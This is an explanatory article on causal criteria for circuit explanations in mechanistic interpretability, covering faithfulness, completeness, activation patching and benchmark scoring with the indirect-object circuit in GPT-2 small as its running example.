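# Faithfulness, completeness and minimality as causal criteria in interpretability

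## Circuits, interventions and the causal vocabulary

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by describing its internal parts. Researchers typically make the causal claim that particular parts produce a particular behaviour. They test such claims by changing those parts while the network runs and observing the output, roughly as a physiologist blocks a nerve and watches the muscle.

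*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three formal criteria for claims of this kind about language models. A set of parts is faithful if it performs a task about as well as the whole model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if every part contributes to the task. Two more criteria, the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency, come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation and apply to any system, not just neural networks. All five require a representation of the network as a graph, a few standard ways to intervene on it, and some causal vocabulary.

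### How a transformer passes information along

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. At the start this vector encodes only the token and its place in the sequence, and each layer then adds more vectors to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

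Two kinds of part do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it compares a "query" vector computed there with "key" vectors computed at the same and earlier positions, and the matches give it a set of weights. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. To say that a head attends to a word means that it puts a large weight there. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms whatever information has arrived. If h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, and we leave out a normalisation step, then

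h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output of layer l + MLP output of layer l.

The final stream is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of everything the heads and MLPs added. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additive form as the main reason transformers are suited to part-by-part analysis. But the parts are not independent. Each head computes its output from the stream that reaches it, so a change in layer 3 alters what later layers compute.

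This computation forms a graph. The nodes are parts such as heads, MLPs or single neurons, and an edge runs from one part to another if the first part's output feeds into the second's input. Information only moves forward, so the graph has no loops. A circuit is a subgraph (some of the nodes and edges) that a researcher proposes as the explanation of one behaviour. "Component" will mean any part that a researcher can intervene on, including edges. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network, and their choices vary a good deal between papers. Wang and colleagues used single attention heads at single token positions as nodes.

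### The running example

They studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, appears twice in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name (here Mary minus John). Over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, the average was 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure leaves out every other token in the vocabulary, and the correct name's probability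 averaged only 49%.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, striking out the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together carry out something like this procedure, in seven classes:

- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and add a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
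- Previous Token Heads copy information about the first "John" one position forward.
- Induction Heads act at the second "John" and use that forward copy. They arrive at much the same signal as the Duplicate Token Heads, by a different route.
- S-Inhibition Heads, of which there are four, act at the last token of the prompt. They pick up the duplication signal and alter the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John".
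- Name Mover Heads, three in number, also act at the last token. They attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it towards the output.
- Negative Name Mover Heads work like Name Movers with the sign reversed, and so lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging spares the model large losses when it is wrong.
- Backup Name Mover Heads do not normally move the name to the output, but take over that job when a researcher disables the regular Name Movers.

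The account covers only attention heads. The MLPs kept running in all the main experiments, and the model could no longer do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were disabled. "The circuit" here therefore means 26 heads working alongside MLPs that nobody has explained.

### Knockout, noising and denoising

A knockout, or ablation, replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given run) with a reference value meant to remove its information. To knock out the Name Mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), the researcher first runs many sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and averages the head's output at the last token. The researcher then runs the Mary-and-John prompt, replaces the head's output with that average, lets all later components recompute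 from the altered stream, and measures the logit difference. The average preserves what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, but it no longer separates Mary from John. Zero is another possible reference value, and the choice can change the result.

The same operation lets a researcher run a circuit "on its own". The researcher knocks out every head outside the circuit, lets the heads inside it compute normally, and treats the resulting output as the circuit's output.

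Knockout needs only one prompt, whereas activation patching needs two: a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour, and a matched corrupted prompt that has been altered so that it doesn't. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions of patching.

A suitable corrupted version of the Mary-and-John prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Here Mary is the repeated name, so the right answer is "John". The score is still Mary minus John, so it is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

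Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what is lost. To test the four S-Inhibition Heads, for example, a researcher saves their outputs on the corrupted prompt, then runs the clean prompt and overwrites their outputs with the saved ones. The correct answer is still "Mary", but the signal that reaches the Name Movers now steers attention away from "Mary" and towards "John". When Wang and colleagues made this swap across their dataset, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, which means the model favoured the wrong name nearly as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

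Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run. The researcher saves the S-Inhibition outputs from the clean prompt, runs the corrupted prompt with those outputs substituted in, and checks whether the score moves back towards "Mary". In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes the usual measure as the patched score minus the corrupted score, divided by the clean score minus the corrupted score, and limited to the range 0 to 1. With made-up scores of 3.5 on the clean run, −3.5 on the corrupted run and 2.1 after the patch, the recovery is 5.6/7, or 0.8.

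Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating denoising as the reverse of noising. The S-Inhibition outputs saved from the clean run already depend on what the Duplicate Token Heads computed in that run. Patching these outputs into the corrupted run can therefore restore "Mary" even while the Duplicate Token Heads remain corrupted, so the recovery is not evidence that those heads are irrelevant.

Patching in either direction also detects only what differs between the two prompts. A component that encodes whether a sentence is in English has much the same activation on two English prompts, so patching it changes almost nothing, even if the model depends on it heavily.

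Researchers can patch edges as well as nodes. Wang and colleagues found most of their circuit with path patching, which sends one head's altered output only to a chosen target and keeps the outputs of the other heads along the way at their original values. This separates the head's direct effect on the target from effects that pass through other heads.

### The network as a structural causal model

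Pearl's framework gives these operations a common definition. A structural causal model, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, has four ingredients:

- exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- endogenous variables V, whose values the model determines;
- a function for each endogenous variable, which computes it from some of the other variables;
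- a probability distribution over U.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all other functions unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two hidden dice. An observer learns only their sum X and their difference Y. If the observer sees that X is 2, Y is certain to be 0, because both dice must show 1. But if somebody writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, which is do(X = 2), the chance that Y is 0 remains 1/6.

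A neural network fits this definition almost directly. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect* that "the compute graph is the causal graph". The prompt is exogenous, the activations and logits are endogenous, and the functions are the network's layers. A knockout of head 9.9 is do(output of 9.9 = average), and the noising run above is a do-operation that sets four head outputs to their values on another prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this reading as standard and counts the distribution of prompts as part of the causal model. A question such as "how much does this head contribute?" can therefore be answered only for a specified set of prompts.

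The prompt determines the logits but usually not the output token, because the program running the model samples the token at random from the resulting probabilities. Sampling noise is therefore a second exogenous variable. It matters for counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a particular run if one thing had been different. To answer them, we take values of the exogenous variables that are consistent with what happened, make the change, and recompute with the same values.

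*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to work out what a language model would have written in a particular run under an intervention. It treats sampling as adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total, which reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens, the logit for "Mary" is 3.5 higher, and the noise in this run favours "John" by 1. The model prints "Mary". If an intervention had cut the logit difference to 0.5, the same noise would have made the model print "John". A fresh run under the intervention, with new noise, would still print "Mary" about 62% of the time, but that probability does not determine what would have happened in the original run.

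Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two models can give the same result for every possible intervention but different counterfactuals. The Gumbel mechanism is therefore an assumption, which they defend partly by precedent. Circuit researchers mostly avoid this problem by using the logit difference as the output. The prompt is then the only outside condition, so a second run on the same prompt gives the counterfactual result.

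### Three questions about a component

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues label seeing, doing and imagining. For a component of a network they become:

- Association: does the component's activity predict the behaviour?
- Intervention: does changing the component change the behaviour, on average over some set of prompts?
- Counterfactual: on this prompt, with this output, would changing the component have altered the output?

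Answers at one level may not carry over to the next, and can point in opposite directions. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of people who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone had to take the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug does harm, but it looks beneficial because doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only naturally resistant patients show, and those patients survive on the drug anyway. The counterfactual question is about individuals. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

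An attention head can mislead in the same way as the drug. Its activity may track the right answer because some earlier component drives both, even though nothing downstream uses the head's output. In a position paper on causality in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often describe evidence of association in the language of intervention or counterfactuals. Most circuit experiments do provide interventional evidence. But the fall from 3.55 to −3.16 is an average over many sentences, which can hide differences between prompts where a component matters a great deal and prompts where it hardly matters.

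Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt as often as they like, whereas nobody can go back and withhold a treatment from a patient who has received it. McGrath and colleagues note that the researcher also knows the causal model "with complete certainty", down to individual parameters. Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic and call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because verifiability depends on the variable. One more run is enough to check a claim about the output of head 9.9. If the claim is about a human concept such as "refusal", researchers must first establish which change in the activations corresponds to a change in that concept and in nothing else, and knowing all the parameters is not enough to establish this.

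### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if supplying it produces the behaviour when that behaviour would otherwise be absent. Knockout and noising test for necessity, and denoising tests for sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda use the more careful phrases "necessary to maintain" and "sufficient to restore".

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. A fuse is necessary for a lamp to light, but it is not sufficient. In a house with both mains power and a generator, either supply is sufficient, so neither is necessary. But the generator is sufficient only because the wiring is in place. Similarly, when a researcher calls an attention head sufficient, the rest of the transformer is still running.

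## Faithfulness: does the circuit reproduce the behaviour on its own?

The most direct test of a proposed circuit is to disable the rest of the model and see whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues turned this test into a number. Let f(C(X); X) be the logit difference on prompt X after a researcher has knocked out every component outside the circuit C. Then

F(C) = the average of f(C(X); X) over the task's prompts,

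and F(M) is the same average for the whole model M, with no knockouts. The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Wang and colleagues set no threshold for "small".

The 26-head circuit has a score F(C) of 3.10, compared with F(M) of 3.56 for the whole model. The gap is 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's score. The circuit makes the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 35 times for the whole model. The 87% figure depends on the kind of knockout, as a later section explains. An incomplete circuit can also have a small gap; for example, a smaller version without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1.

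AI researchers also call a model's written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the answer. If a model writes out a calculation but in fact recognised the question and recalled the answer, its reasoning is unfaithful in this sense. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, also want explanations that reflect a model's underlying process, but they measure how closely the damaged model's outputs match the intact model's. Circuit faithfulness is always a comparison of outputs, and it doesn't test what the model writes about itself or the researcher's account of what each head does.

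### A scale with a floor and a ceiling

The 87% figure is based on the assumption that an empty circuit would score zero. That should be roughly right for Wang and colleagues' knockouts, because they replace activations with averages over sentences with unrelated names, which don't favour Mary over John. But many researchers instead use activations from a corrupted prompt. If that prompt has the opposite answer, an empty circuit scores well below zero.

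Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore use a normalised version:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is the task score, usually the logit difference, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which the researcher has patched every candidate component. Suppose the intact model scores 3.5, the circuit 2.2 and the empty circuit −3. The plain ratio is 2.2/3.5, or 0.63, while the normalised score is 5.2/6.5, or 0.8. A normalised score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the intact model.

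Papers differ on when to take the average. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores before dividing. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) divides on each prompt and then averages the ratios, which can give a very different answer if the model's score is near zero on some prompts. Suppose the floor is zero and, on two prompts, the model scores 4 and 0.1 while the circuit scores 3 and 0.5. The ratio of averages is 1.75/2.05, or about 0.85. The average of the ratios 0.75 and 5 is about 2.9.

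Scores above 1 can also arise without any such quirk, because some components work against the behaviour. For example, if the Name Movers add 5 to the logit difference and the Negative Name Movers subtract 1.5, the model scores 3.5. A circuit that includes only the Name Movers would score 5, a larger margin for the right answer than the model's, and its faithfulness (again with a floor of zero) would be 1.43.

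Hanna and Mueller reported an extreme case from their study of how Pythia-70m, a small language model, continues ambiguous fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma next would mean that the politician signed the bill, while "was" would make the bill the subject of a new clause. Their circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-describe an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A circuit of 65 features had a faithfulness of 3.48, while a circuit of 155 features for a related kind of sentence scored only 0.20.

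Hanna and Mueller took the score of 3.48 to mean that the circuit probably lacked many features with a negative effect. When they lowered the threshold for including a feature, the score moved unevenly towards 1, and it took many hundreds of features to get close. Averaging per-prompt ratios may also have inflated the score. Under Wang and colleagues' original definition, which uses the absolute gap, a circuit that overshoots this far is clearly unfaithful.

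### Errors that cancel

F(C) is an average, so a circuit can match the model's average without matching the model on any prompt. The following invented example has two prompts, two candidate circuits and, for simplicity, only two tokens, "Mary" and "John". The last column uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares entire probability distributions. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the model's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to the circuit's. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

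| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Gap between averages | Mean absolute gap per prompt | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Circuit A | 7 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.61 |
| Circuit B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.007 |

Circuit A gets a perfect score on Wang and colleagues' measure even though it gives the wrong name on the second prompt. Circuit B follows the model closely on every prompt but scores worse. Circuit B ranks higher if we take the gap between circuit and model on each prompt before averaging, or if we use KL divergence.

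KL divergence also changes what the circuit has to explain. The logit difference covers only the two names, so it would not penalise a circuit that chooses correctly between Mary and John but makes "the" far too likely. KL divergence would penalise that error substantially. The right measure depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the choice between the two names or the model's whole prediction.

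### Scoring many circuit sizes at once

The whole model is perfectly faithful to itself, so a faithfulness score means little without the size of the circuit. Most automatic methods rank components by importance and leave the cut-off to the researcher. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, removes that choice by testing each ranking at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them. If C_k is the circuit that contains a proportion k of the connections, the benchmark's two scores are

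CPR = ∫₀¹ faithfulness(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − faithfulness(C_k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and lower is better. The benchmark approximates both areas from the ten measured points.

Three idealised rankings show how CPR and CMD can disagree. A perfect ranking has a faithfulness of 1 at every circuit size, so its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0. With a useless ranking, faithfulness might stay at 0 until the circuit holds half the connections and then rise linearly to 1. This gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, close to the CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75 that Mueller and colleagues measured for random rankings. A third ranking puts all the helpful components first, so faithfulness is 2 up to the halfway point and then falls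 linearly to 1 as the harmful components are added. Its CPR of 1.75 is much better than the perfect ranking's, but its CMD is 0.75, the same as the useless ranking's.

Mueller and colleagues intended this split. They argue that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims. CPR serves the aim of finding the components that help a model perform a task, while CMD serves the aim of finding every component that affects the task, whether it helps or hurts.

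*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components. These components have large effects, so they enter the circuit early and lower its performance. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to list important components. But a small circuit full of components that oppose the behaviour doesn't act like the model, and CMD is meant to measure that difference.

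The choice of score now largely determines which method leads the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on MIB in which one entry combined several ranking methods and achieved a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. CMD is never smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, so the entry must have used different sets of circuits for the two scores.

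By September 2026 the overshoot had grown much larger. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, reported first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns a ranking of components by gradient descent. At each step it draws a circuit size at random, patches the components ranked too low to be included, and adjusts the ranking to raise the logit difference. Training for the highest possible difference naturally produces overshoot. By the inequality above, these circuits have an average CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than random.

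Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, checked the leader's released circuits at a coarser level, with whole heads and MLPs as components. Over twelve combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD summed to 1.0 for the leader and 9.1 for their own method, where 12 would be perfect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, a method based on modified gradients, had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

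Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR. Overshoot at one circuit size can offset failure at another, and circuits containing 50% to 100% of the model make up half of the area, although a circuit that large would not count as an explanation. CMD shares the second flaw. In an example from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, using the model Qwen3, very small circuits built from one ranking recover the behaviour, while circuits built from another do nothing until they include about 1% of the components, and then overshoot. The second ranking still scores higher on CPR, by 1.01 to 0.94, and narrowly better on CMD. Both groups propose alternatives that give small circuits more weight, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues add measures of the effect of removing the circuit.

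### Sufficient in a damaged network

In causal terms, a faithfulness test applies do(activation = reference value) to every component outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour continues. A good faithfulness score therefore supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient to maintain the average score on the tested prompts when everything else is held at reference values. It doesn't establish that the circuit is necessary.

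Researchers sometimes test a circuit by denoising instead, which means restoring its components' clean activations in a run on a corrupted prompt. Miller and colleagues point out that this test is more permissive, because the restored components send clean signals to everything downstream, including along connections outside the circuit. By contrast, if every connection outside the circuit carries corrupted activations, information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

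Either way, the circuit runs in conditions that never occur in normal use. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) called this "context distortion" and asked whether it leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They paired circuits of equal size that four automatic methods had found for four language tasks. For each pair, they compared the circuits' KL scores with how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on fresh prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score agreed with the intact model less often.

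Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer when two tokens are nearly tied, while a large change elsewhere may flip nothing. To test whether damage to the rest of the model also contributed, Geng and colleagues selected 100 cases where the disagreement persisted and restored some of the intact model's signals. The preference reversed in 96 of them. Because they chose both the cases and the signals, this shows that damage outside the circuit can produce a wrong ranking, but not how often it does. The agreement measure has a similar weakness to the measure it is meant to check, because Geng and colleagues also computed it with activations outside the circuit replaced by those from other prompts.

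### The same task in a different format

A faithfulness score is also specific to one distribution of prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the indirect-object circuit on prompts where its supposed procedure of ruling out the repeated name should fail. Their first variant inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. The second also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and John twice. If the circuit suppresses whichever name occurs most often, it should now answer "John".

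| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model did worse on the new prompts. Wang and colleagues had already seen this on similar prompts, but they tested only the whole model, not the circuit. The circuit's performance hardly dropped, and it outperformed the whole model on the prompts that, according to its description, it can't solve.

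Nainani and colleagues traced this to the knockouts. The original circuit includes a path to the Duplicate Token Heads only from the second "John", because on ordinary prompts no other word's path mattered much. Testing the circuit knocks out all the other paths, including the one from the second "Mary", so the heads can detect only John as a duplicate and the later heads suppress John every time. In the intact model, one of the S-Inhibition Heads (8.6) splits its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it gives more than twice as much to "John".

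Restoring the paths from the extra occurrences of "Mary" brought the circuit back below the model, with ratios of 0.77 and 0.79. This added 10 edges to the original 110 for the first variant and 20 for the second, but no heads. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises well, since all 26 heads reappear and the old edges make up 92% and 85% of the new circuits. They built the new circuits by extending the old one, which favours overlap, but they also found no new head with a substantial effect when they searched with path patching. The set of heads seems to carry over to the new formats, but the original faithfulness score does not. The simple rule of striking out the repeated name also fails to carry over, because it gives no answer when both names repeat.

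## Completeness: does the circuit match the model under further damage?

A circuit can match the whole model's score and still leave out half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical chains of components, C1 and C2. The chains share no components and run in parallel, and the model performs the task as long as at least one of them works. Suppose the score F is 1 when the model performs the task and 0 when it doesn't. C1 alone and the whole model both score 1, so C1 is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only C1 leaves out C2, which does the same work on every prompt.

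The omission becomes visible if the researcher damages the circuit and the model in the same way and then compares them again. For any subset K of the circuit C, the incompleteness score is

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|,

where the backslash means "without". To get F(M \ K), the researcher knocks out only K and leaves the rest of the model running. To get F(C \ K), the researcher knocks out K and also everything outside the circuit. The circuit is complete if the score is small for every possible K, from the empty set up to the whole of C.

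Suppose the proposed circuit is C1, and take K = C1:

1. C1 without C1 is empty, so neither chain is running and F(C \ K) = 0.
2. The model without C1 still has C2, so F(M \ K) = 1.
3. The incompleteness score is |0 − 1| = 1, as bad as it can be.

If the proposed circuit contains both chains, knocking out C1 leaves C2 running in both the circuit and the model, and the score is 0. The score is also 0 for every other K, so this circuit is complete.

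### The indirect-object circuit under damage

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backups to their circuit, then used three kinds of K to look for any remaining mismatch: ten random subsets of the circuit, each class of heads in turn, and sets from a greedy search. The search builds K one head at a time, each time drawing ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and adding the one whose removal changes the score most.

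The random subsets and the whole classes all gave small incompleteness scores. The greedy search found sets that scored up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but the two figures are unrelated. A gap that large would arise, for example, if the model still scored 3.3 after the damage and the circuit only 0.2. One of the sets consists of two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. Most of the sets mix classes like this, and Wang and colleagues could not work out from them what the circuit was missing.

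They ran the same tests on the smaller, "naive" circuit, whose faithfulness gap was only 0.1. It has 13 heads and lacks three lesser heads as well as the backups and the Negative Name Movers. Its gap is probably smaller than the full circuit's because the effects of the missing heads partly cancel. Knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the naive circuit is incomplete, since the model did much better than the circuit after the same knockouts. Under the greedy search, however, the naive and full circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

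The definition covers every K, so one subset with a large score is enough to make a circuit incomplete. The 26-head circuit is incomplete by this standard, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails their hardest tests. The results support only the narrower claim that the circuit responds much as the model does to the loss of any one class of heads and to a handful of random knockouts. In this respect it improves on the naive circuit, even though the naive circuit is more faithful.

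### What a search can miss

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and each one requires two averages over the prompts. At one second per subset, the full test would take about two years on one machine, which is slow but conceivable. Nainani and colleagues used a version of the same circuit described by its 110 edges. That version has about 10³³ subsets, so testing them all is infeasible.

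Random sampling is a weak substitute. A random subset includes each head with probability one half, so each draw removes about 13 of the 26 heads. If a mismatch appears only when five particular heads are all missing, each draw has a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five, and there is a 73% chance that none of ten draws will. Even a draw that does remove all five also removes about ten other heads, which may break both the circuit and the model and hide the difference. Testing whole classes one at a time can't reveal a mismatch that depends on heads from several classes.

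The greedy search can also miss the worst mismatch. If two heads can each compensate for the other's removal, removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither stands out as the first to remove. The algorithm as printed by Wang and colleagues also chooses the head that most changes the circuit's own score, rather than the one that most widens the gap between circuit and model. The figure of 3.09 is therefore a lower bound on the worst mismatch.

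Researchers can avoid the search by choosing one K in advance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, took K to be the three Name Movers and compared how much the model and the circuit each lose without them:

D(C) = |(F(M) − F(M \ K)) − (F(C) − F(C \ K))|.

On their prompts, the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57. A version of the indirect-object circuit without backups had a D of 0.47, and adding eight random heads did not improve it (0.50). The documented circuit, which includes the backups that Wang and colleagues identified, had a D of 0.30.

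Gong and colleagues' method ranks heads by how much their effect on the output grows when the Name Movers are removed. Adding its top eight heads to the version without backups gave a score of 0.24, although on average only four of the eight were documented backups. A cruder ranking, by the size of each head's effect after the removal, scored even better, 0.18, though only one of its eight heads was a documented backup. Quite different sets of heads can therefore score well at a single K, so a low score there is poor evidence that a researcher has found the right heads.

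### Objections to the definition

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post by Niels and Iván on the online forum LessWrong that came out of a research training programme in 2023–24, criticises the completeness criterion. They point out that if K is the empty set, the incompleteness score is |F(C) − F(M)|, which is the faithfulness gap. An unfaithful circuit is therefore also incomplete. They would prefer criteria that measure separate things, because a bad completeness score may only show that the circuit is unfaithful.

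The observation is correct, but the problem is minor. Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit that stays similar to the model under knockouts, and a circuit that differs from the model before any knockout already fails that test. A researcher can also separate faithfulness from completeness by reporting the gap at the empty set alongside the others. For the 26-head circuit that gap is 0.46, so poor faithfulness explains little of the 3.09. Gong and colleagues' D subtracts the empty-set gap.

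Niels and Iván also note that removing a component can make an incomplete circuit complete. In their example, one node does the whole task while two others output constants that cancel. A circuit with the useful node and only one of the constants fails the test until a researcher removes the constant. The name "completeness" is more at fault here than the test, since in ordinary language something incomplete lacks a part. A component that makes the circuit behave unlike the model is a defect in an explanation, so the circuit should score badly. But the test takes the absolute value of the difference between model and circuit, which discards the sign, and the sign would help researchers decide what to look for. If the damaged model outperforms the damaged circuit, something outside the circuit is probably helping. If the circuit outperforms the model, it may lack components that oppose the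 behaviour.

Their most serious complaint is that the test only removes parts of the circuit and never adds anything, although the purpose of a completeness test seems to be to find missing parts. This complaint is partly unfair. The test compares the circuit with M \ K, where all the omitted components are still running, so it can detect that C2 is missing. But it doesn't identify the missing component, and it can miss some omissions. Suppose that two heads outside the circuit always add 2 and −2 to the logit difference. Their contributions cancel in M \ K whatever K is, so the circuit passes without them, even though knocking out either head alone would change the model's score by 2.

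### The removal test

Many later papers use "completeness" for a much simpler test, in which the researcher knocks out the whole circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and checks that the behaviour disappears. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, used this version because the full subset test is intractable and they considered random sampling unreliable. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, described both definitions and chose the simpler one for the same reason.

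The removal test is the subset test with K = C. The circuit without K is then empty, so if an empty circuit scores about zero, a small incompleteness score means that the model without the circuit also scores about zero. Faithfulness is the subset test with K empty. A circuit can pass both of these tests and still fail when K is only part of the circuit.

Suppose each chain in Wang and colleagues' example has two components and needs both to work. C1 consists of a1 and b1, and C2 consists of a2 and b2.

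| Proposed circuit | Circuit alone, F(C) | Model without the circuit, F(M \ C) | Largest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a1, a2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a1, b1, a2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a1, b1, a2, b2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit of a1 and b1 is faithful but fails the removal test, because the model can still perform the task through C2. The circuit of a1 and a2 passes the removal test, since removing them breaks both chains, but it can't perform the task on its own. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest circuit that passes the removal test must include a component from every alternative route, but needs only one of several components that have to work together.

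The circuit of a1, b1 and a2 is faithful and passes the removal test, but it leaves out b2. The subset test with K = {a1} reveals the omission. Removing a1 leaves the circuit with no working chain, so it scores 0, while the model still has C2 and scores 1. Only the circuit with all four components passes every test.

Something like the second row occurs in practice. Yu and colleagues tested a circuit that ACDC, an automatic search method, had found for the indirect-object task. They knocked out components by setting their activations to zero. With the circuit alone, the model chose the right name 51.6% of the time, and without the circuit it did so 50.6% of the time. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the circuit passes the removal test but is useless as an explanation of how the model gets the answer. A circuit found by their own method scored 100% alone, and the model scored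 49.2% without it, but even these results don't rule out an omission like that of b2.

The removal test takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and detects a fully independent alternative route. But it tests only a single subset, which is an odd remedy if the trouble with the original test is that researchers sample too few. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes circuits for recognising whether a noun refers to something alive, goes further by removing each circuit and then rerunning the search on what was left of the model. In all four models, the search found almost nothing that could do the task, though the researchers caution that it could have missed a backup spread over a very large number of edges.

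Readers have to check which completeness test a paper used and whether higher or lower scores are better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a completeness of 0.2 for a circuit of 11 neurons, on a scale where 0 is perfect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), higher scores are better. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of 75 cases and to 0.44% in the other six, which have a completeness of 0.998.

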